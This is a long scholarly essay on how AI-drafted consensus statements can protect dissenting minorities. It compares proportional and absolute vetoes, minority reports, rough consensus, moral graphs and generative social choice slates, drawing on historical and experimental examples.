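The history of abolition shows how a group that seeks agreement can mishandle dissenters who are right. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and took it to their local Quaker meeting. Quakers traditionally decide by seeking unity rather than counting votes. The local meeting found the matter too weighty and passed it to a regional meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting declined to give a judgment, so the protest was set aside without anyone having to refute it. Philadelphia's Quakers finally forbade their members to own slaves in 1776.

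The Quakers still turned against slavery decades before Britain or the United States abolished it, so seeking unity did not stop them, but it did make the question easy to postpone. The meetings also did not consult the people who were enslaved, and the four protesters were a tiny minority of those they did consult.

The case for keeping dissent on record gets stronger the longer a text is supposed to last. Suppose a text has a 20% chance of containing a serious moral mistake that does equal harm every year the text is in force. The expected harm is 0.2 years' worth if the text binds people for one year, and 10 years' worth if it binds them for 50. Now suppose that, where there is a mistake, a published objection helps people correct it halfway through the term. This prevents an expected 0.1 years of harm for the one-year text and 5 years for the 50-year text, and printing the objection costs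 the same in both cases. The real gap may be larger, because a text can become mistaken as conditions change, and because the people who remember the original argument eventually die.

Most minority views do not turn out to be right. People remember the abolitionists because they won, and have forgotten countless other small groups who were just as certain but wrong. By 1833 the defenders of slavery had themselves become the losing side in Parliament, and they were still wrong. Being outnumbered is very weak evidence of being right. So the argument from error supports keeping objections where people can find them, which takes little effort, but not giving in to them, which could do great harm. Even keeping them has a limit, since a good objection may be hard to find in a document that prints fifty bad ones.

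Another reply is that a joint text can be provisional. This works well for a policy that a group reviews every year, and it fits Habermas's view that minorities accept a decision for the time being. But permission to revise helps little if nobody revises, and few Habermolt users changed the opinions their agents had submitted. Revision also goes better when the text comes with a review date and the original objections, so reviewers don't have to rediscover them.

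Some texts should be hard to change, though. Few people would want a constitutional ban on slavery to expire every ten years unless the public renewed it. The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1865, bans slavery with no expiry date, which protects people whom a later majority might want to exploit. But the amendment also permits involuntary servitude as punishment for a crime, an exception that campaigners have spent years trying to remove.

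## The case for minority vetoes

A group can protect its dissenters by giving them the power to reject a text. A partial veto lets dissenters strike out the texts they like least, though the group still issues a statement, while an absolute veto lets them stop the group from issuing anything. Most of the recent technical work is on partial vetoes. Absolute vetoes have long been used in politics, with mixed results.

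### A veto in proportion to size

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group of voters should be able to rule out a share of the options equal to its own share of the electorate. If 30% of voters agree on which options are worst, they can rule out the bottom 30%, whatever the other voters want. The options that no coalition can rule out form the proportional veto core, which Moulin proved always contains at least one option.

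Moulin had a fixed list of candidates in mind, but a language model can write an endless supply of texts. Chooi and colleagues therefore count probabilities instead of candidates. Take a coalition T in a group of n people. Its members can block a text a if there is a set S of other texts such that every member prefers every text in S to a, and

share of S > 1 − |T|/n

The share of S is the probability that the model writes a statement from S when asked for one. So a coalition of 30% must agree that more than 70% of what the model might write is better than a.

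In the invented voting-age example, suppose the model is equally likely to write the sharp majority text (A), the vague text (B), or the report of the split (C).

| Text | Strongest objectors | What they all prefer | Its share | Share they need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the 40 | B and C | 66.7% | over 60% | they block it |
| B | the 60 | A | 33.3% | over 40% | it survives |
| C | all 100 | B | 33.3% | over 0% | they block it |

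The veto prevents an override by blocking a text the forty rated 1.5 out of 7. Any united bloc of 34 or more could have done the same. But the veto doesn't prevent dilution, because the vague text wins. The rule counts more heavily against the honest report than against the majority text, because everyone likes the vague text a little better than the honest report. For the forty, the difference is a tenth of a point, but the rule uses only rankings.

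The veto also lets a minority block the insulting summary that can win under the Schulze method. If insulting summaries are 1% of the output, the insulted minority prefers the other 99%, so it can block the insulting ones as long as it makes up more than 1% of the voters.

However, a proportional veto gives small groups little power, regardless of how much they stand to lose, because it depends only on how many people object. The five people living next to the proposed incinerator could strike out the 5% of drafts they like least. If half of the drafts supported the site, most of those drafts would remain.

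### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can ask every voter about every possible text, so Chooi and colleagues allow some error, a tolerance called ε (epsilon). A coalition then needs to prefer a share of more than 1 − |T|/n + ε. Their method for finding a text that passes this test is simple:

1. The model writes a large number of texts.
2. Software picks a person at random, who strikes out the remaining text they like least.
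3. This repeats, with a new random draw each time, until one text is left.

A group with 30% of the people gets about 30% of the strikes. Suppose the last text left were one that a coalition should have blocked. Whenever a member of the coalition struck a text, this winner was still available, so the member must have liked the struck text less than the winner. The coalition therefore never struck any of the texts that all its members prefer to the winner. But then the texts they all prefer, the texts they struck and the winner would add up to more texts than the model wrote, which is impossible.

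The number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. At 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 texts and nearly as many strikes for a tolerance of 0.1, and about 48,000 texts for a tolerance of 0.05. These numbers don't depend on the size of the population. But with 10,800 texts, the first person drawn would have to find the worst of them all, and if people only compared two texts at a time, the procedure would take about 58 million comparisons. In practice, a preference predictor would have to choose which texts to strike, and the guarantee would then cover predicted opinions, which may be wrong.

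Producing an acceptable text is much easier than identifying it. At a tolerance of 0.1, a set of 30 texts has at least a 95% chance of including an acceptable one. Even the 16 drafts in one of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections would include one at least 81% of the time, if the drafts were independent samples, so the machine probably already has an acceptable draft.

A loose tolerance can remove the protection altogether. At 0.1, a coalition of 10% or less cannot block anything. In the voting-age example, the forty can block text A only while the tolerance is below 0.067, so a tolerance of 0.1 would allow A again.

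### How the usual methods score

The smallest tolerance at which a text survives is a measure of how far it falls short of the ideal, with lower scores being better. Chooi and colleagues used this to compare methods on simulated voters. They had a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each of them and rank all the statements from each person's point of view. Each method saw only 20 people and 20 statements, but its winner was scored against all 100. These are the average scores:

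| Method | Abortion | Range over six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000–0.0014 |
| Borda count (points for each rank) | 0.0075 | 0.0005–0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030–0.0108 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 0.0865 | 0.0128–0.0865 |
| New text by a model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0045–0.0200 |
| New text by a model given 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0025–0.0095 |
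| Statement picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.0072–0.0609 |

Plurality did worse than a random pick on every topic. Schulze's scores, where lower is better, were about ten times higher than the veto rule's but still very low, around 1% at worst, which is mildly reassuring about the Habermas Machine. But these scores were averages over a varied population, and a population split into two solid blocs is a harder case. In the voting-age example, Schulze picks text A, which scores 0.067.

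The paper's summary describes the texts that the language model wrote itself as scoring better than Schulze, but even the version that saw the rankings did so on only two of the six topics. A model that knew nothing about anyone's opinions scored better on five of the six topics than one that had read 20 people's statements (without their rankings). A text written without knowing what people think can hardly express their common ground. It probably scored well because it contained little to object to, which is another sign that a veto test cannot distinguish agreement from blandness.

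A model's judgment of what is inoffensive also depends on the audience it assumes. When the simulated voters were all conservatives, the uninformed model's abortion statements averaged 0.28, well above the 0.18 for a random pick. Giving the model 20 statements and the rankings lowered its average only to 0.20, while the veto rule's average stayed at 0.001.

### Who decides what the model writes

A coalition's power depends on how often the model writes each kind of text, and whoever picks the model and the prompt controls that. If a different prompt made the model write text A half of the time, the forty would prefer only half of the output to A, short of the 60% they need to block it. The sixty would prefer half of the output to B, more than the 40% they need, so they could block B and A would win. The result flips when A makes up 40% of the output.

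Chooi and colleagues rightly acknowledge that the distribution of texts has to be broadly acceptable to the voters, so the group needs some agreement before it can start looking for a text to agree on. One of their suggestions, which sounds like the fairest, is to have the model write each text from the point of view of a randomly chosen member. But if the model wrote text A for each of the sixty, A would make up 60% of the output and win. If the majority's texts varied, the forty could strike out the two-thirds they liked least, and one of the milder texts would win. That may be about as much influence as 40% of a group can fairly claim, but it doesn't let them veto the majority's position.

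Voting theorists face the same choice when they decide how much weight each option gets. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes a family of veto rules that range from equal weights, which protect minorities best, to weights based on first-choice votes, which give the majority more power. Equal weights can leave the group as a whole less satisfied. If people and texts are points on a map, and a person's dissatisfaction is their distance from the chosen text, then equal weights with m texts can make total dissatisfaction up to 2m − 1 times the lowest possible, which is 5 times with three texts and 31 times with 16. With first-choice weights it is never more than 3 times the lowest possible, and no rule that uses only rankings and no chance can guarantee a lower limit. These are worst cases, and ordinary results would be much closer. But first-choice weights also give text A 60%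 of the weight, so the rule with the best guarantee for the group as a whole still overrides the forty.

Rankings also fail to show whether people find an option acceptable at all. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) let voters mark the options they accept, and don't let anyone help block an option they have accepted. This makes a big difference to the voting-age example. If people accept any text they rate 4 or higher, the forty can still block A, but nobody can block C, so the vague text (B) and the honest report (C) both survive. Someone still has to choose between them, and B would win if the choice were based on popularity.

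With this change alone, though, unpopular options can survive. In each of nine surveys taken around real elections, most voters did not accept at least one of the surviving candidates, and in the typical survey the least popular survivor had 4% approval. A better version compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of the option, not with the whole electorate. Under this rule, 10% of the voters can always rule out about 11% of the options, and 40% can rule out about 67%. No option survives without the approval of at least half the voters. If no text is that popular, the group gets no text, an outcome the Habermas Machine does not allow.

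Dong and colleagues also give some idea of how often a veto would matter. They looked at 319 cases in which people had judged four AI answers to an ethical question. In 50 of them, at least one answer had majority approval even though a minority was large and united enough to block it.

### Fairness while the text is being written

These vetoes all work on finished drafts, so they cannot restore a reason that every draft leaves out. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tried to make the drafting process itself fair.

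A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson prompt a model with each member's opinion in turn and record how likely each possible next token is. This gives every partial statement a score for each member. Their best-performing method keeps four partial statements and extends each one. It then ranks the results by their lowest score for any member and keeps the top four, repeating these steps until the statement is finished.

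On three questions from the Habermas Machine data, these statements had an average perplexity of 2.87 for the worst-off member, compared with 9.67 for an imitation of the Habermas Machine using ordinary prompts and 15.69 for the machine's original statements. Perplexity here is roughly how poorly a model prompted with that member's opinion predicts the text, so lower is better. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, both wrote and scored the new statements, and the search optimized the same kind of score that the test measured. In a separate check, the model's scores correlated only weakly with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. No one in the experiments was asked whether the new statements represented them better.

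Blair and Larson have a guarantee for a lottery over statements, but the method offers none for a single statement. Under the lottery, no coalition could use its share of the probability to make its members better off. If sixty people cared only about one text and forty only about an opposing one, the lottery would pick the first with 60% probability and the second with 40%. This is fair before the draw, but one side loses completely once a text is picked.

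Favoring the worst-off member also gives one person with an unusual opinion as much protection as forty people would get. This helps the lone dissenter, who has almost no power under a proportional veto, but it also rewards anyone who submits a more extreme opinion than they really hold.

### Keeping points out or getting them in

People could also vote on the separate points of a statement. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) compares giving a minority a fair share of the points it likes with letting it remove a fair share of those it dislikes.

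These claims can conflict. Suppose the hundred people must choose two of four points: lower the voting age, keep the voting age, teach more civics in schools, and publish turnout figures. The sixty rank lowering the age first, then civics, then turnout figures, and keeping the age last. The forty rank keeping the age first and lowering it last, with the same two points in between. A standard rule for proportional representation includes any point that more than a third of the voters rank first, so the statement would call for both lowering the voting age and keeping it. The veto rule that Aziz, Guo and Lederer propose lets any group of more than a third of the voters remove a point they all rank last. Each group would remove the other's first choice, and the statement would recommend civics lessons and turnout figures.

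Aziz and colleagues warn that representation could force contradictory points into a joint statement. They think keeping out strongly opposed points matters more, because everyone has to accept the whole text. This makes sense if readers will assume that every member agrees with every sentence. But in this example the veto removed the only two points that addressed the question.

In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) prove that when the result is a full ranking, a strong form of veto protection is equivalent to a strong form of proportional representation with every ranking reversed. A method that provides one can therefore provide the other. The designer still has to decide whether it matters more to include people's favorites or to exclude their least favorites.

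Checking the result is also harder with separate points. A computer can quickly work out whether any coalition is entitled to block a single text chosen from a finite list. For a selection of several points, Aziz and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A minority that suspects unfair treatment might therefore struggle to prove it.

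### The right to block any text

An absolute veto is simpler, since the text fails if the objectors reject it. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, is the classic analysis and compares two costs of any voting rule. External costs are what people expect to lose when others make decisions against their interests. They fall as more people have to consent, reaching zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting enough people to agree. They rise as more people have to consent, steeply near unanimity, because each remaining person can demand larger concessions. The best rule has the lowest total cost. Simple majority has no special status in this model, and decisions that could badly hurt people call for a stricter rule.

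Probably the best argument for giving minorities more power to block when an AI does the drafting is that AI can lower decision costs. Let q be the share of people who must consent, and suppose that external costs are 100(1 − q)² and decision costs are 50q². The total is lowest when q is two-thirds. If AI cut decision costs to 10q², the best threshold would rise to about 91%. The formulas are invented, but it is plausible that lower decision costs would raise the best threshold.

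The weakness of this argument is that AI makes compromises easier to write but doesn't make people offer them. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play the representatives of three groups. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all of which left some group worse off. Unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. Good deals were rare because proposers seldom offered them, even though each of these games included one plan that would have helped all three groups. Under unanimity, that plan reached a final vote in only two of 24 cases.

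In all 60 games of a follow-up experiment, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but the proposer put such a plan to the vote only six times. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. These were mid-sized models following simple instructions to get the most for their own group, and stronger ones might do better. Still, a veto does not let objectors put their own compromise on the ballot. Ali notes that always putting the objector's request to a vote would have offered a plan good for everyone in all 60 games, although the study did not test that rule. An AI drafter could easily do this by adding each objector's preferred wording to the ballot.

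Objectors can also be mistaken. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) simulates several parties voting on changes to a rule they all use. Under unanimity, a party that was wrong vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 cases. Under a two-thirds majority, the two parties unaffected by a harmful change voted it through against the third. The conflicts went away when a veto counted only if an independent tester had rechecked the disputed cases. This could work for factual objections, such as a claim that a road is damaging a reef, but a tester can't settle questions of value, such as whether 16-year-olds ought to vote.

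### Hold-outs

Individual vetoes become unworkable in large groups, even if each member is unlikely to use one. If each member independently has a 1% chance of blocking a text, a group of five adopts it 95% of the time, a group of 100 adopts it 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never adopts it.

The most famous warning against vetoes comes from the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, where a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Nobles valued this right, known as the liberum veto, as a defense against royal tyranny. A deputy first used it to break up a session in 1652, and over the following century magnates and foreign governments paid deputies to do the same. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Only one session passed any legislation during the 30-year reign of Augustus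 III. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country. The Commonwealth had other weaknesses, including a small army, but the veto gave its neighbors a cheap way to keep it weak.

The European Union has done better. Its member governments must agree unanimously on tax, most foreign policy and the admission of new members, and they regularly reach decisions. They meet constantly and need one another's cooperation, which discourages them from blocking decisions. But some still use the veto to get concessions on other matters. In 2020 Cyprus held up sanctions on officials in Belarus while it pressed for action against Turkey. In December 2022 Hungary dropped its opposition to a minimum corporate tax and to a loan for Ukraine, in a deal that also reduced the amount of EU money frozen over its rule-of-law problems.

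A year later, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. Members of consensus bodies often do something similar when they stand aside, letting a proposal pass without endorsing it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models this choice and shows that a proposal can pass without a single active supporter. The official record looks the same whether members were enthusiastic or tired of arguing, so a rule that gives everyone a veto can still conceal disagreement. It can also weaken proposals, because in the model the member least willing to let a proposal pass determines how demanding it can be, no matter how many others want more.

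### The advantage of the status quo

Doing nothing can also hurt people, which complicates Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity eliminates external costs. The political theorist Brian Barry imagined five passengers in a railway compartment with no sign to say whether smoking is allowed. One smoker can make the other four breathe smoke if they need unanimity to ban smoking, and one nonsmoker can stop the other four from smoking if they need unanimity to allow it. Under either rule a single passenger can veto a change, so who benefits depends on whether smoking is allowed to begin with.

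The countries that govern Antarctica decide by consensus, and their records suggest that this favors existing arrangements. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals submitted to treaty meetings since 1991. Members immediately adopted 80% of the proposals to revise an existing arrangement but only 38% of the proposals for something new. Revisions are often routine, so the veto may not explain the whole gap. Still, in 2025 members updated the management plan for one colony of emperor penguins but could not agree on special protection for the species.

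A veto is especially dangerous when the people harmed by the status quo have no vote. John C. Calhoun, the American senator who defended slavery, argued in *A Disquisition on Government* (1851) that each major interest in a country should be able to block measures against it. He cited Poland as evidence that a government could last for centuries under such vetoes. The minority he wanted to protect was the slaveholding South, and his scheme gave enslaved people no veto. Deciding by consensus had likewise let Philadelphia's Quakers put off the question of slavery for decades.

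A veto usually protects an existing agreement, but an expiry date gives the advantage to those who want the agreement to end. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia have needed unanimous renewal every six months, so a single government could end them by refusing. A group could likewise publish a statement that lapses unless its minorities agree to renew it. This arrangement would suit a statement of policy better than a statement of basic rights.

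### Making it easier to prevent than to require

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a middle course in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), his proposal for an AI that infers humanity's better-informed wishes. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed, taking into account their strength and clarity as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, confused preference held by 60%. He also proposed that the AI should need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to require one, and more agreement the more narrowly it was going to steer the future. Yudkowsky soon considered the document outdated, but the lower threshold for preventing an outcome is useful without the rest of the proposal.

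The argument for minority vetoes is that people can usually retry an action they wrongly blocked, but may be unable to reverse one they wrongly allowed. This is very persuasive when applied to a powerful AI that could reshape the world. It is less persuasive for kidney allocation, where patients die while the old rules stay in place.

A group could apply the asymmetry to a jointly drafted text by setting two thresholds. It might adopt a text if at least half of its members support it and fewer than a quarter object, while everyone else stands aside. The forty could then block text A, and either B or C could still pass. Hold-outs would have much less power than under an individual veto. If 1,000 members each had a 1% chance of objecting, about 10 would object, far short of the 250 needed to block a text. But the five incinerator neighbors would also be far short of the threshold, and lowering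 it to 5% for them would give the same power to every other faction of that size.

People can also present almost any demand as preventing something. Suppose a group is writing rules for a chatbot, and some members want to ban it from discussing contraception with teenagers. They would say they are only preventing harm, but a teenager looking for information would say they are imposing their values. If bans needed little support, small groups could fill the text with them. The group could instead let a minority delete a sentence but never add one. Even then, if the text doesn't cover contraception, the company that trained the chatbot will decide how it responds when a teenager asks.

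## The case for minority reports and maps of disagreement

When a minority removes a sentence from a joint text, readers never learn that anyone disagreed about it. The group could instead keep the sentence and print the objection beside it. Dissenters can also write a minority report, organizers can publish a map of who holds which view and why, or the group can issue several statements rather than one.

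These designs guard mainly against concealment rather than override. They should also reduce dilution, because a drafter who can print a disagreement has less reason to use vague wording to avoid it.

### Minority reports

Citizens' juries, in which a few dozen randomly selected people study a question and advise a government, can combine a high voting threshold with a record of dissent. *What is a Citizens’ Jury?*, published by newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that promotes such juries, recommends requiring 80% support for a final decision. Reports can also note minority views. According to the foundation, juries rarely need to vote and are often unanimous.

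Minority reports protect groups that are too small to block a text under the threshold. On a jury of 43, nine members could block a recommendation, but eight could only write a dissent. In the voting-age example, the forty opponents of votes at 16 could stop the majority's text. The five people living next to the proposed incinerator could not, so they would badly need a minority report.

France went further in its citizens' convention on the end of life, whose final report gives vote shares throughout. For 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023, 184 randomly selected people discussed whether the country's rules on end-of-life care suited every situation. CESE, the state advisory council that hosted the convention, published the report. About 97% of members thought end-of-life care needed improvement, and 76% wanted to allow assisted dying.

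The summary gives the reasons of the 23% who opposed assisted dying right after the majority's. They said that few people knew about the existing 2016 law, which allows deep sedation until death, and that France should apply it fully first. They also feared for vulnerable people and worried about the strong reluctance of some health workers.

The report also shows disagreements within the majority that the 76% figure alone would have hidden. In the votes on how to allow assisted dying, 40% wanted a free choice between assisted suicide, where patients take the drug themselves, and euthanasia, where someone else gives it. Another 28% wanted euthanasia only as an exception, 10% wanted assisted suicide alone and 3% wanted euthanasia alone.

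Members adopted the whole report with 92% support, according to CESE. If the same people took part in both votes, 23% opposed assisted dying but at most 8% rejected the report, so at least about two-thirds of the opponents approved a document that recommended it. They may have done so partly because of the 65 proposals on better care, many of which had over 80% support. Still, the vote is good evidence that dissenters will ratify a text that states their objection fairly. Nobody offered the French members a vaguer alternative, though, like the one that beat the honest report of the split in the invented voting-age example.

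The printed percentages describe the members, not the French public. newDemocracy (2023) notes that the organizers balanced the membership by gender, age, region, education, type of area and profession. Some organizers also wanted to balance it by religion and attitudes, but they decided against it because asking about religion is sensitive in France. Religious opponents could therefore have been over- or underrepresented by chance.

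### Whether anyone used the dissent

When the convention delivered its report, the president of the National Assembly, Yaël Braun-Pivet, promised that every member of parliament would read every line. The doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin wondered whether they would.

A committee hearing in April 2025, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 60* (2025), provides better evidence. The committee heard one member of the convention who supported assisted dying and one who opposed it. The opponent, Soline Castel, listed five objections, including that assisted dying might relieve the family's suffering more than the patient's, and that many patients are reassured that doctors have no power to end a life.

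Several legislators questioned her. René Pilato, who supports assisted dying, asked what fundamentally troubled her about the new right. Philippe Vigier disputed her claim that the current bill had weaker safeguards than an earlier one. So legislators were still engaging with the minority's case two years after the convention ended.

It is much harder to show that the dissent changed anything. Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi sur le droit* (2026) reports that the National Assembly gave the bill final approval in July 2026, by 291 votes to 241, after the Senate had rejected it three times. The bill lets health workers refuse to take part, which answers one of the minority's worries, but the convention as a whole had also voted for a conscience clause. With 241 votes against the bill, parliament would surely have heard these objections without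 any convention.

In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, about two dozen randomly selected voters spend several days studying a ballot measure. They then write a one-page statement for the official pamphlet that the state sends to households. The statement contains their main findings and a case for and against the measure. Early statements also gave the number of panelists on each side.

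In 2010, 21 of 24 panelists opposed a measure that set longer mandatory sentences for certain sex offenders and repeat drunk drivers. In a survey experiment by John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and their colleagues, people who read the panel's statement became much less likely to support the measure. They moved toward the panel's majority, so the experiment doesn't show that the three dissenters' paragraph had any effect. The measure then passed with about 57% of the vote. A small minority on a panel can agree with most voters, which is another reason to print its case.

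### Objections that the majority must answer

A majority can print an objection and then ignore it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a stricter rule called rough consensus. Pete Resnick explained it in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014).

The chair of a working group looks for objections rather than counting votes. If somebody says a proposal has a flaw, the group has to consider the objection on its merits and either change the proposal or explain why the drawback is worth accepting. Resnick writes that rough consensus exists when "all issues are addressed, but not necessarily accommodated", so the objector may still be unhappy at the end.

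The number of people on each side matters little under this rule. According to Resnick, a group might not have rough consensus even when a hundred people support a proposal and five oppose it, because the five may have found a problem that nobody has dealt with. It might have rough consensus with five people in favor and a hundred against, if the hundred are only repeating a complaint that the group has already answered.

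Under this rule, the Quakers' yearly meeting could not have set aside the 1688 protest against slavery without replying to it. The rule would also be easy to add to an AI drafter. The Habermas Machine already collects a written critique from every member, and it could publish each one next to the change it led to or the reason for leaving the text unchanged.

Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult. Language models can write a plausible reply to almost anything, so people would have to judge the replies. In the IETF, the chair decides, and anyone who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal. Engineers also have tests they can agree on, such as whether a protocol overloads a network. On a question of value, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, the majority can often say only that it understood the objection and disagrees, which amounts to a minority report with a reply attached.

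### Maps of who thinks what

A minority report works best when there are two sides. The French convention had eight "opinion groups", whose positions ranged from only applying the existing law to allowing assisted dying without any medical condition. Members formed the groups about halfway through, worked out each group's arguments, and eventually put 19 possible models to the vote. Von Fedak, who observed the convention in person, calls the groups an innovation. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the organizers had promised to preserve every shade of opinion in the final document.

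Polis software draws a similar map by grouping participants who vote alike. Low and colleagues contrast this map of disagreement with Habermolt's single statement, which is meant to give a group something to act on. But a platform can publish both. Habermolt shows the winner and how the agents ranked all the candidate statements, so visitors can see whether the winner was popular or merely tolerable. Google's Jigsaw unit built Sensemaker, a set of tools that summarizes large consultations under separate headings for common ground and differences of opinion. Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it with Polis in 2025 to collect residents' ideas for the area's future.

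Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed a map of values, which they call a moral graph. It records which values people judge to be wiser than others, and in which situations. They intended it as a guide for training AI systems and tried it on 500 Americans, chosen to match the country by age, sex and political affiliation. It works like this:

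1. Each participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. In one of them, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
2. A chatbot interviews the participant about what they would pay attention to when answering. It condenses the reply into a "values card", which the participant can edit.
3. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants say whether the person became wiser.
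4. Where a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second.
5. The software ranks the values with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well.

The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph, whether or not others had judged it the wisest. These are very good ratings for such divisive questions. But participants judged fairness after seeing only their own value and two neighbors, one that others had voted wiser and one less wise, so they were rating their value's place in the graph and not the whole graph.

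PageRank can also help people with relevant experience. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 interviews with participants who had had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one value on one topic, but it is a promising sign for small groups with a lot at stake.

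As a record of dissent, though, the moral graph has serious gaps. It includes an arrow only if a majority supports it, so a minority's judgment that its own value is wiser does not appear. When participants disagreed about two values and no third value reconciled them, which happened about 4% of the time, the researchers left the conflict out. They also ignored one small cycle, in which the arrows led from value to value and back to the start. These choices make sense for training a chatbot, but they remove the disputes that a map of disagreement ought to show. Publishing a list of the omitted conflicts would fix most of these gaps.

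The interviews filter out dissent as well. If someone begins with "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices in their own life until it reaches something more personal. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as an advantage, because slogans can hide values that people share. In their data, people whose first answers were more ideological were no less likely to say that the final values expressed what they cared about. But someone who wants abortion banned has a political demand as well as a personal value, and the card has no place for the demand.

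The stories are another weak point. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may come from good storytelling. They acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people.

### Several statements in place of one

A group can avoid much of this by publishing a few statements that contradict one another. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with a language model, which writes a short list of statements called a slate. Each statement is meant to express the whole viewpoint of one part of the group. Chooi and colleagues point out that a slate can protect minorities without common ground within each statement, whereas a single text from the proportional veto core requires it.

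The slate should satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. Suppose there are n people and k statements. The software assigns each person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down). The slate meets the condition if some such assignment leaves no group of people S with a legitimate complaint. The group has a complaint if there is a statement a, which could be any statement at all, and a rating level θ (theta) such that:

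- S contains at least n/k people,
- everyone in S would rate a at θ or higher, and
- everyone in S rates the statement assigned to them below θ.

With 100 people and five statements, n/k is 20, so a group needs about 20% of the people to have any guarantee. The five incinerator neighbors would have no guarantee unless the slate had at least 20 statements.

Even for larger groups, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it is broken only if 20 like-minded people are all badly served. Suppose 20 people would all give the same statement the top rating. The guarantee holds as long as one of them gets a statement they rate that highly, however badly the other 19 do. In general, up to 19 members of a like-minded group can be badly served. Of the forty opponents of votes at 16, at least 21 would get a statement they liked as much as the best one the forty could agree on.

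To find a slate of five statements for 100 people, Fish and colleagues' method first looks for a statement that 20 of them would all like. It scores each candidate by how much the least satisfied of its 20 biggest fans likes it, and picks the one with the highest score. It then assigns those 20 people to that statement and repeats the search with the remaining 80, until it has five statements.

To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all rate the same statement 6. Until the software assigns one of them, all 20 are available, so it could choose that statement and get 20 ratings of 6. The software always picks the best statement it can find by this measure, so the first of the 20 it assigns must get a statement that person rates at least 6. The last 20 people in the whole process may fare worse, because they share whatever statement suits the people left over, who may not have much in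 common.

The proof assumes that the language model writes the best possible statements and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. To test the method with a real model, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion in August 2024 and had GPT-4o produce five statements. Three were clearly in favor of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal abortion in cases of special hardship.

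A fresh sample of 100 people rated these statements from 0 to 6 for how well each captured their view. They also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing everyone's answers. For each slate, the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Full method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
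| People captured "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| People captured "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| People captured less than "well" (below 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint, using the other slate's statements | 5 | 9 |

These ratings are excellent, especially on abortion. The average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so people generally disliked most of the statements but found one that fitted their views. The single prompt did nearly as well as the full method, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from allowing five statements. The full method adds a guarantee and perhaps a slightly better result for people with outlying views.

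Neither slate left a group of 20 people with a complaint. The full method's largest dissatisfied group was five people, who gave the top rating to a statement from the other slate that called for criminalizing abortion in all cases. A slate of five statements can omit a view held by 5% of people and still pass the test, because the threshold is 20%.

Fish and colleagues had a good reason for having each statement express a complete viewpoint. They argue that if people could be represented by partial agreement with several statements, the slate would consist of vague, inoffensive ones.

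### Sharing out the words

A fixed number of statements can also hide how many people hold each opinion. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each opinion represents everybody, but it makes the 9-to-1 split look even. Their version of the method, PROSE, gives the slate a budget of words instead. A tenth of the people control a tenth of the words, and the software decides how many statements to write.

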